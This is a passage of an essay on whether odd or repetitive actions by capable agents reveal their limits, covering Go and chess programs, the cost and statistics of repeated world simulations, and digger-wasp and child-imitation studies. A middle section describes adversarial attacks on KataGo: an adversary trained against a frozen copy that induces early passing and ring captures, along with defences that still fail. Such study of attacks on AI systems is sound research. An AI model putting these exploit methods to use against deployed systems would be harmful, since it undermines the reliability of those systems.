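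Other games show the same gap between very strong play and perfect play. Husna and Müller describe earlier work in which Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learns in the same way as KataGo, could not handle some difficult endings with only five pieces, even with its strongest network and a deep search. When researchers solved the board game Awari, they found that the two best programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

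### Agents that are efficient relative to an observer

Most odd moves can't be checked against an exact solution, so an observer has to decide whether to trust the program or their own judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI and the main contributor to the online encyclopedia Arbital, proposed a standard for when to trust the program. Arbital's entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to an observer if its strategy, judged by its own goals, is always at least as good as the best one the observer can think of. An efficient agent can still make mistakes, but none that this observer could have corrected.

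The standard comes from the view that share prices often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can predict in which direction. If an investor has noticed that a company makes popular games, so have the people selling the shares.

Suppose such an agent picks X when we think Y would have served its goal better. Then Y has a flaw we missed, X is better than we realise, or the agent was not efficient relative to us after all. People who use the argument tend to forget the last possibility because they have usually assumed the agent's efficiency at the start.

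Yudkowsky applied the idea to AlphaGo in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written during its match against Lee. He noted that professional commentators had thought the early games were close, or even that Lee was ahead, until the advantage seemed to shift. He suspected that it had never shifted, and that AlphaGo may have been increasing its chance of winning all along without building a lead in territory that people could see. On this view, a professional who thought AlphaGo had made a mistake should have concluded that they had misjudged the position.

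Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game, playing some very strange moves. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss partly invalidated what he had written, and called the program "superhuman with bugs". He now thought it played mostly moves that look stupid because they are too clever for people, plus a few that really are stupid. This description is more accurate than the original but much less useful to a spectator, who cannot tell which kind of move they are looking at.

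Sources differ on how far the standard applies to chess. In the same article, Yudkowsky says that it applies unchanged to chess programs, even against the smartest human. The Arbital entry says that modern chess programs are far stronger than any person, but that their apparent mistakes may still be real ones, and we shouldn't dismiss out of hand the idea that a human has found a better move. It treats a chess program as efficient only relative to a player who is not an international grandmaster with hours to think. The endgame results support the Arbital entry's more cautious view.

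We can presume that a seemingly bad move is good only if the player is much better than we are. A player who is only somewhat better will usually win, but will also make blunders that we correctly recognise. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates this with the former world champion Magnus Carlsen in the online supplement *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to most of us, we should look for what we missed, but the chess program Stockfish can show that the same move was a mistake. Whether an odd move by Carlsen is evidence of a limit therefore depends on the skill of the observer who finds it odd.

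Readers of the Arbital entry disagreed about how useful the idea is. One commenter objected that few arguments about superintelligence rest on it, because they usually concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and such systems can be valuable or dangerous long before they are smarter in every way. A defender of the idea replied that it gives a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish when a human can easily think of a better plan, but conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

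This objection seems right, and it matters for odd moves in particular. To trust a program over your own judgement about one move, you only need to know how often it is right when the two of you disagree. You don't need to assume that it never makes a mistake you could catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a club player has checked 1,000 past disagreements with a chess program and the program was right in 995. The player should trust the program next time, though it will be wrong in about one disagreement in 200. Against a grandmaster, the program might be right in 950 out of 1,000, and either figure could be quite different for an unusual type of position. If we assume the program is efficient, we treat a high success rate as a perfect one and overlook the exceptions we want to know about.

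### Predicting the result but not the moves

A player who trusts a program in this way can be nearly certain that it will beat them and still have little idea what it will do next. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much smarter than himself. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. But Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game much better than the moves.

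Arbital shows how strange this is with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. You therefore make the same predictions about each player's next move, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

Suppose your opponent makes a move to which you gave only a 1% chance. Against Deep Blue, you should expect to lose sooner than you thought, since it must have found a move better than all those you considered more likely. Against RandomBlue, you should expect to win sooner, because the random draw probably produced a bad move.

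If you don't know whether you are playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue, a surprising move doesn't help you work out which it is. RandomBlue makes each move exactly as often as you expect Deep Blue to make it, so the two probabilities in Bayes' rule are equal and cancel out. You can find out only from what happens next, when your position either collapses or improves. Whether the move is a sign of strength or weakness depends on what you already knew about the player, so a record of past results is much better evidence of ability than how a single move looks.

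Unpredictability is not itself a sign of strength either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program may be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about. This may explain many anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things.

### Simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

The strongest evidence that a superhuman program can make plain mistakes comes from an attack on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began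 against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the official computer rules gave the adversary more territory. Many Go players would say that KataGo had really won those games. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

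They then trained another adversary against the corrected version, and its wins are much harder to dismiss. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes KataGo over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

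The adversary is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every human professional. Ranking the players on a single scale of strength cannot account for all three results.

People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used versions of the trick against several other leading programs.

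KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own approach, which by then included much more training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. The third was a different type of network. KataGo's network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suspected that this was why it misjudged large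 rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

All three defences lost to newly trained attackers that used some form of the ring:

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
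| KataGo, December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did stop attacks the program had already encountered, and they made new ones harder to find. One attacker won 81% of its games against the arms-race version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. As of mid-2024, though, none of the defended programs was as hard to fool as a person, and a beginner can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation.

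They also found an attack that did not use a ring, in which KataGo gives up two stones for nothing, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position then forbids the recapture, but the exchange would not have helped KataGo even without that rule. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the number it needs to play at a superhuman level.

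The two stones look much like AlphaGo's slack endgame moves, since in both cases a very strong program gives something away for no visible reason. But here all four premises behind the inference from waste hold. KataGo's goal is to win, the stones matter because losing them loses the game, a better move is available, and nothing suggests that KataGo is trying to do anything else. The observer can fairly conclude that KataGo has a limit. The only visible difference from the endgame moves was that KataGo went on to lose, whereas AlphaGo won its games.

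KataGo is still strong at Go despite these losses. The attacker had an advantage that no human opponent normally gets, because it could practise indefinitely against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. A professional who could not adapt after earlier games might have exploitable habits too, though probably not one as crude as this. KataGo's wins against ordinary opponents show the least it can do against them, and losing to the ring doesn't change that. The losses show a limit on its narrower ability to judge whether a large ring of stones is safe.

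That ceiling should change how an observer reads KataGo's odd moves only in some positions. In an ordinary game against a professional, an odd move by KataGo is probably good, because its record comes from games like that one. If there is a large ring on the board and the opponent seems to be playing badly, the record is much weaker evidence, and an amateur who thinks KataGo is about to lose the ring may well be right.

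## Running the same simulation many times

An observer can check KataGo's odd moves against a long record of games, but nobody has such a record for the agent that runs the same simulation a thousand times, especially if each run covers a planet's whole history. Whether the repetition is a sign of weakness depends on how many resources a run uses, what the agent wants to learn, and whether it could learn that another way.

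### What one run would cost

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimates what it would take to simulate every human mental life so far. The paper asks whether we are in such a simulation ourselves, but the cost estimate stands on its own. It multiplies

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per brain per second.

The lower figure for the brain comes from scaling up a piece of the retina whose work engineers had already reproduced on a computer. The higher one comes from counting the brain's connections and how often they fire. Bostrom rounds the result to between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, although the numbers multiply out to between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷. For comparison, he uses a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet, built from designs people already understand, could do 10⁴² operations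 per second.

Simulating all of human mental history would take at most a millionth of what this computer does in one second by Bostrom's rounded figures, or 15 millionths by the unrounded ones. At the higher figure, a thousand complete histories would take the computer at most 0.015 seconds, so running them would hardly be extravagant.

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, reaches the opposite conclusion about detailed simulation. He starts from physical limits on how much information a region of space can hold and how fast any device can process it. He argues that even a coarse simulation of the Earth must get the most energetic neutrinos right, because people have detected them after they passed through the planet. He therefore uses their wavelength, about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm, as the coarsest acceptable resolution. Storing the Earth at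 that resolution takes 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits. Encoding them would use about as much energy as the Sun emits in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage.

Running the simulation is much harder. Light crosses one of these tiny distances in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so a simulated second takes about 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. Vazza gives the job to a black hole, which would be the fastest computer that known physics allows. One simulated second still takes between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 1.3 million to 95 million years. (The paper converts the lower figure to 14 million years, which seems to be a slip.)

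At one operation per bit per step, Vazza's coarse simulation of the Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second. That is more than 10⁴⁵ times Bostrom's higher figure for the whole of human mental history. The gap is so large because Vazza's simulation computes every part of the planet all the time, while Bostrom's figure covers little besides brains. Bostrom's simulator leaves out the fine structure of the Earth's interior, compresses distant stars, and fills in microscopic detail when somebody looks.

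Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, therefore replies that Vazza's criticism misses the point. Edge and Brown (2026), who published a commentary on Vazza's paper, give the same reply at more length in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They compare Bostrom's simulation to a video game, which draws a wall without computing its molecules. Vazza had anticipated this reply and thought that giving many people consistent experiences would soon become as demanding as simulating the planet, once some of them did physics experiments. Edge and Brown answer that he asserts this without arguing for it.

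Their reply works for an agent interested in people's lives. The simulator can give a neutrino detector a plausible reading without following the particle through the rock. For an agent that wants to know how the physics plays out, Vazza's kind of estimate is closer. His figures depend heavily on the time step. With steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, a simulated second takes at most a few hours, though the power needed could match that of a bright quasar. Bostrom's estimate is also uncertain, because it leaves out the computation needed to keep billions of people's filled-in details consistent with one another.

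Neither estimate supports treating repetition as a sign of weakness. If a run takes as few resources as Bostrom thinks, repeating it uses almost nothing that the agent could value. If a run takes as many as Vazza thinks, an agent that has finished even one has resources that our physics seems to rule out, and finishing a thousand would take even more.

### Why a capable agent might repeat a run

Repeating a simulation is mainly useful when the runs differ, either because they include random events or because the agent varies the starting conditions. An observer who sees the same program start a thousand times may not be able to tell whether the runs differ.

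Suppose the runs differ, and the agent wants to know the chance p that a history ends in a certain way. After N independent runs, it can use the share of runs that ended that way as its estimate. The standard error, which measures how far this share typically falls from p, is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

The error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. About 95% of the time, the share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. If the true chance is 30% and the agent wants to be within one percentage point of it, it needs

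N = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 8,067 runs.

A thousand runs would give a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take over 800,000 runs. Observing rare outcomes takes even more runs. If something happens in one history in a million, the agent has to run about three million histories to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

These formulas don't depend on the agent's intelligence. A more intelligent agent might find a way to avoid sampling, but if it samples independent runs, its error shrinks no faster than any other agent's.

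Human statisticians also use samples on the scale of a thousand runs. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, collect some rules of thumb from the statistical literature. One is that 100 samples are often enough, but that 2,500 or more may be necessary to avoid missing rare events. Another is that a sufficiently precise interval takes 600 samples, or even 3,746.

### How many runs are worth their cost

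More runs give a better estimate but also cost more, so an agent that values its resources should stop at some point. A simple model shows where. It is only an illustration, since a real agent's costs may not have this form. Let the agent's total loss be

L(N) = Vσ²/N + cN

Here σ² is the variance of a single run's result, so σ²/N is the expected squared error of the average. V is what each unit of squared error costs the agent, and c is what each run costs. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. The slope of the loss is −Vσ²/N² + c, which is zero when

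N = σ√(V/c)

Suppose σ is 0.5, V is 4 million and c is 1. The best number of runs is then 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000. If computing becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the best number rises by a factor of 100, to 100,000, but total spending on runs falls from 1,000 units to 10. An observer who counts runs will therefore think the agent with cheaper computing is more wasteful, even though it looks less wasteful when judged by total cost.

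So this model predicts that more powerful agents will repeat a simulation more times, other things being equal. The formula also gives c = Vσ²/N², so an observer who knew how much the answer mattered (V) and how variable the runs were (σ²) could work out from the number of runs how much of a burden each run was to the agent. Without knowing V, the observer can't tell an agent with few resources that badly needs the answer from one with plenty that is mildly curious.

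The idea of treating a computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks comes partly from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from their book *Do the Right Thing*, Liu (1999) writes that an agent should not compute when the loss of time would outweigh the gain, or when the result cannot make a difference.

The second situation could give an observer better evidence of waste than the number of runs. Suppose the agent will intervene in a real planet's history if the chance of disaster there is above 20%. After 1,000 runs its estimate is 30%, about seven standard errors above the threshold, so another 7,000 runs would almost certainly not change its decision. If the threshold were 29%, they easily could. To judge whether the extra runs are wasteful, the observer has to know what decision they are for, which is harder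 to see than the runs themselves.

People seem to go to the other extreme and run only a few simulations. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues describe, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for, say, 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best possible prediction from real baking times, but individual guesses varied as if each person had imagined only one or a few cakes. Vul and colleagues argue that imagining so few can be the best policy over many decisions, because imagining more takes time.

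In this example with invented numbers, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Each time, one option has a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. The agent can learn which is better only by drawing samples, and each sample points to that option 70% of the time. If the agent follows a single sample, it chooses correctly 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With three samples and a majority vote it gets 61%, and with unlimited samples 70%. If acting takes one second and each sample a tenth of a second, one sample gives 0.58 ÷ 1.1 = 0.53 correct choices per second, and three give 0.61 ÷ 1.3 = 0.47. If samples were 1,000 times faster, the number that gives the most correct choices per second would rise from one to about 50.

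A person who uses one sample and a machine that uses 50 could therefore both be doing as well as their circumstances allow. The person uses fewer because each sample takes them more time or effort.

Real agents will not run a simulation exactly the right number of times. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that choosing computations optimally is itself intractable, and propose a method for learning to do it approximately. Even a very capable agent will probably make some runs that a perfect planner would skip. Those extra runs would show that the agent is not all-powerful, which is as much as Mill could hope to infer from the eye.

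### Whether the agent could skip the run

All this assumes the agent has to run the simulation at all. In *Dreams of AIXI*, Jacob Cannell (2010) argues that any very powerful intelligence will run many simulations, whatever its goals. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. To predict what happens next, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some of those programs would amount to simulations of whole universes. Cannell concludes that simulation is the core of intelligence, and that as agents approach this ideal, they will run more simulations and more faithful ones.

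The inference from AIXI to real agents is weak. A commenter on the post objected that a universe like ours has too little time and memory for such a search, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits, while the essay *Simulation Inferences* uses an estimate of 10⁸⁶ particles in the observable universe. Any real agent must therefore predict in some other way, and we can't infer from AIXI how much of that would be simulation.

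Richard Hollerith, who also replied to Cannell in 2010, thought that a superintelligence would almost never run a program to learn about it. Someone who wants a chess program cares whether it obeys the rules and wins, and someone who wants banking software cares whether it blocks unauthorised transactions. A sufficiently skilled programmer can prove such properties from the program's text, and nobody needs to know everything else the program will do.

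Cannell replied that engineers simulate a chip with billions of transistors before they build it, and that no general method can predict a program's output faster than running it. Hollerith then wrote a short program to sum a list of numbers, said he had never run it, and offered $10 for an input that would make it fail. A commenter, wnoise, suggested a circular list, which has no end. Hollerith accepted this but pointed out that wnoise hadn't run the program either. So reasoning alone was enough to write the program and find its bug, but it had also left Hollerith too confident that the program was correct.

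Cannell's claim about general methods is close to a theorem. Suppose a predictor can take any program that outputs yes or no within t steps and work out its output in far fewer than t steps. Then we can write a contrary program that takes the text of a program, uses the predictor to find what that program would output when given its own text, and outputs the opposite. Because the predictor is so fast, the contrary program finishes within t steps. When the contrary program is given its own text, it outputs the opposite of what the predictor predicts, so the predictor is wrong and no such predictor can exist.

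This is the main idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, for any reasonable time limit, there are problems that a computer can solve within that limit but not within a substantially shorter one, however intelligent its program is.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but Hollerith needs only methods that work for the programs an agent cares about. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar point about many results in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. These results typically concern exact answers in the worst case, and people often don't need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is hard in general, but people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had a route through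 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome much faster than following it step by step. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some computations have no large shortcut. Proving this for a particular process is much harder, so an observer usually knows only that nobody has found a shortcut yet.

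Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many living neighbours they have. The obvious method is to update every cell at every step. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm instead stores what happened to each block of cells and reuses the result whenever the same block appears again. This can save an enormous amount of computation for patterns with a lot of repetition. An agent that wanted only the final state of a very regular pattern, and updated every cell a trillion times to get it, would be missing a method that people already know.

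Repeated squaring shows how a shortcut can depend on knowledge. The task is to start with 2 and, t times in a row, square the number and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. If n is the product of two large secret primes, the only known ways to get the result are to find the primes or to do the squarings one after another. Someone who knows the primes p and q can instead divide 2ᵗ by (p − 1)(q − 1), keep the remainder r, and calculate the remainder of 2ʳ after dividing by n. With n = 7 × 11 = 77 and ten squarings, 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The answer is 2⁴ = 16, the same as doing all ten squarings.

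An observer who knew the primes and watched an agent do trillions of squarings could conclude that the agent probably didn't know them. The inferred limit would be one missing piece of knowledge. Without knowing the primes, the observer would have no reason to call the squarings wasteful.

Hollerith's argument is strongest for programs written to be understood, because programmers avoid designs they can't reason about. Nobody designed a planet's history to be understood, but an agent may want to know only one thing about it, such as whether anyone builds a spacecraft, and this may be much easier to predict than the whole. Cannell's best examples are of opponents. He pointed out that a perfect copy of someone's chess program would let him build a program that beats it. The attack on KataGo worked in much the same way, since the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

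Neither of them settles whether the agent needs to run the simulation a thousand times. Even if there is no shortcut for computing a single history, the agent may not need to compute all thousand from beginning to end.

### Cheaper ways to learn the same thing

If many histories share a beginning, the agent can simulate the beginning once, save it, and restart from there with small changes. Suppose it wants 1,000 versions of a 10,000-year history that differ only in the last century, and each year takes the same amount of computation. Running every version in full would take 10 million simulated years. Running the first 9,900 years once and the last century 1,000 times would take 109,900, or about 1/91 of the computation. Bostrom's simulators can also return to a saved state and rerun a few seconds if somebody inside notices a mistake.

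However, all the branches share one early history, so they show what could have followed from it but not how typical it was. An agent that wants to know how often life produces a technological civilisation at all has to vary the early history too.

The agent can also reduce the number of runs it needs by using importance sampling, which means running the relevant cases more often than they would really occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose an outcome can happen only after a plague that strikes in one history in 10,000, and then happens 1% of the time. Its overall chance is one in a million, so the agent would need about 100 million ordinary runs to estimate it with a standard error of a tenth of its value. If the agent already knows how likely the plague is, it can put a plague in every run and divide the share of runs with the outcome by 10,000. It then needs only about 9,900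 runs for the same precision.

Coarser models save even more computation. Engineers do not simulate cars or aeroplanes molecule by molecule. An agent that only wants to know what sort of AI humans would build has little reason to simulate every butterfly, and it might not need to simulate conscious people either. Simulation Inferences gives figures for emulators of old games machines. An early Nintendo NES emulator ran on 25 MHz processors, while a much more accurate one needs 1,600 MHz. A simulation of every transistor in the 1972 game Pong runs at no more than ten frames per second on a 3,000 MHz processor.

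But a coarse model may be wrong in the same direction every time, and running it more times won't average that error away. The agent might need some detailed runs to find out how far it can trust the coarse ones. It might also lack a good theory of what it can safely leave out, and that would be a fairly specific capability limit.

These methods reduce the computation needed to get an answer, but most still involve repetition. The agent in the examples above restarts from a save point 1,000 times or runs 9,900 plagues. An observer would learn more from full, detailed reruns that all begin at the same distant starting point. Even these might be sensible if computing power is plentiful and time for planning is scarce. Programmers often leave a slow program running overnight because improving it would take an hour of their time.

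An agent could also rely on abstract reasoning instead of simulation, as Hollerith expected, or it could use both. The first few theoretical insights may take far fewer resources than any simulation, but later ones tend to be harder to find, and at some point the agent may learn more from another thousand runs than from another year of thought.

### What the proposed motives would reveal

The small amount of computing a simulation needs doesn't explain why an agent would simulate histories. Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, argues that if resources are finite and there are astronomically many things to do that each need very little, only a few of them will get done. This is a good correction to Bostrom's figures. An agent that could run a history with a millionth of a second's work could also use that computing time for countless other things, so it may still value it.

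Simon Lermen made a related objection in 2026. He would not collect thousands of stones and arrange them in prime-numbered piles, however rich he was, and he suspects that a superintelligence would care as little about simulating its ancestors. In his view, the simulations must be useful, and there must be no better way to achieve the same thing. A commenter replied that people would be very interested in simulating the origin of life, even though the first organisms were far simpler than we are.

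Grace and Lermen give reasons to expect few agents to run such simulations. If an observer has already found an agent that does, those reasons are evidence that it has an unusually strong motive. That motive may reveal a selective limit, a weakness in one ability that leaves the others intact.

One proposed motive is to predict rivals. A superintelligence that expected to meet others in space might simulate many biological histories to see what kinds of AI evolved creatures tend to build. Running these simulations would imply that it cannot work out its rivals' likely goals by theory or observation. It would probably also have to end each run before the simulated AI grew too large, so it could learn how its rivals start out but not what they do at full strength. A commenter thought that such an agent would do better to build weapons and study game theory, which may be true, but it could do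 both and still run the simulations.

In Cannell's gentler version, the first civilisation to spread through the galaxy finds many planets that already have life, and it simulates each one's future to decide whether to intervene. The civilisation's limit is that it can't foresee the effects of an intervention with less computation than these simulations take. We can't foresee them at all, so it would be odd to conclude that this civilisation was weaker than we are.

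Another suggestion is that the simulators want to solve philosophy. A civilisation might have enormous computing power but be bad at philosophy, so it simulates other civilisations and copies their work. This would be a selective limit, because the simulators could model billions of minds but could not solve philosophical problems that some of those minds can.

Awkwardly, the suggestion requires the simulators to recognise good philosophy without being able to produce it. This is possible, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but people also disagree about how to check philosophical answers. One critic asked why the simulators would not just build a philosopher, using the same criteria they would use to choose a civilisation. A defender replied that philosophical progress may depend on a whole society whose members argue with and motivate one another. A philosopher who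 knew it was working for aliens might also try to deceive them, whereas people who don't think they are in a simulation have their own reasons to get the answers right.

Some motives for rerunning history would imply no limit on ability. Simulation Inferences suggests that historians would love to rerun the past, and that a species so fond of video games might simulate whole worlds for fun. A historian's reruns would suggest missing records. Each run shows only what might have happened, so the reruns would not restore those records, but many runs could show which stories fit the surviving evidence. An agent that simulates history for fun need not be missing anything. Bostrom (2003) doubts both motives, because simulated history might have almost no scientific value to beings so far beyond us, and they could get pleasure much more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly.

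How the agent uses the results would help an observer choose between these explanations. If it stops every run before the inhabitants build AI and keeps only their philosophy books, it probably needs help with philosophy. If it watches each run to the end and keeps nothing, it may simply enjoy watching.

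## Pointless actions in wasps, children and animal displays

Biologists can experiment on animals that repeat their actions, which is impossible with a hypothetical simulator. The best-known example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone for a moment, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again.

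The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he moved one wasp's cricket forty times and that she never varied her routine. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this report entered cognitive science. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in 1963 and compared the wasp's routine to a computer subroutine. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word in discussing free will, to express the worry that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

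### Wasps that changed their routine

Fabre's own results were mixed. Every wasp he tested in one colony kept going back into the burrow alone. In another colony some distance away, wasps of the same species changed their behaviour after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. Wasps in a third place behaved like the first ones. Fabre decided that the repetitive wasps were the normal case but, as Keijzer points out, gave no reason. He believed that God had created each species with its behaviour, and the repetitive wasps suited that view.

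Wooldridge probably took the story from a 1931 biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book also describes an American wasp that did eventually drag its prey straight in. Wooldridge left this out, and so did the people who quoted him.

The American wasp belonged to the entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, who tested it on three days. Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann later ran the same test on other wasps, some of which hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers. Keijzer collects the results:

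| Researcher | Species | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp repeated its visit 40 times; wasps in another colony soon stopped |
| The Peckhams, 1905 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp stopped after 4, 4 and 7 repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 stopped sooner, and 9 gave up or did not finish |

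Brockmann's figures suggest that even forty repeats are weaker evidence than they seem that a wasp cannot change its routine. Nine of her wasps gave up or did not finish, and 12 of the other 22 never changed their routine. If every wasp had a 4% chance of changing it at each trial, about 54% would still be repeating it after 15 trials (0.96¹⁵), and about one in five after forty. Real wasps probably differ from one another, and Fabre tested a different species. Still, a wasp that could have changed its routine on any trial could easily produce his result.

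More trials of the same kind would give a better estimate of that chance but would not explain why the wasp goes back in. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they come out facing their prey. These wasps cannot skip the visit without learning a new way to turn. Turning round can't be the whole explanation, because *A. sabulosa* wasps that turned round above ground repeated the visit just as often. Parasites may get into the burrow, which would be a reason to look again. Brockmann thought that wasps reposition their prey and go back in because prey pulled in badly can easily get stuck.

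Checking the burrow takes little time, so it needn't be useful often. If catching a cricket takes an hour and a check takes ten seconds (both figures are invented), the check is worth making when it has more than a 1 in 360 chance of saving the cricket. A wasp that checks forty times has spent less than seven minutes protecting an hour's work, though a person would surely have stopped by the fortieth check.

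### Why changing the situation tells more than counting

A wasp that goes back into its burrow forty times may be blindly following a routine, or it may have a good reason to check. To tell which, an observer has to change something that would affect the wasp's behaviour in only one of those cases.

Baerends and his future wife did this with *A. adriaansei*, which looks after several nests at once. The wasp visits each nest without bringing a caterpillar, and later returns with more food. The couple gave wasps plaster nests in which they could count the caterpillars and change their number. The wasps based how much food they brought on what they had found during the visit, and the effect lasted through the day and into the next. A wasp following a fixed routine would have brought the same number of caterpillars whatever was in the nest, so these visits were inspections.

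The same species went back into its nest up to twenty times when Baerends moved its caterpillar. An observer who saw only that test would think the wasp could hardly learn anything, while one who saw only the plaster nests would think it could keep track of several larvae after visiting each once. The repetition may well reveal a limit, but only on how the wasp retrieves prey. The method resembles Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model's output is an attempt at a task, which also checks whether the output changes when something relevant does.

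Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on Fabre's wasp. An experimenter could block the burrow or put a parasite in it while moving the cricket. If the wasp came out and dragged the cricket in anyway, its visit to the burrow was probably not a check.

Keijzer suggests that people find the story convincing partly because the experimenter controls the wasp. In a 2003 study, Barrett and Johnson found that viewers usually saw a display as alive, but not when they could start it themselves. If the same happens with wasps, the animal seems like a mere machine partly because the experiment lets us make it repeat itself.

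### Needless steps that children copy and chimpanzees drop

Children can be more persistent than Fabre's wasp. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who, after watching a demonstration, twisted a useless pin 161 times. Nobody concludes from this that three-year-olds are less intelligent than wasps, but what the twisting does show is less clear.

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. A person showed each of them how to get a reward out of a box. The person first removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a stick into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier and did nothing. The person then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward, which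 was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children.

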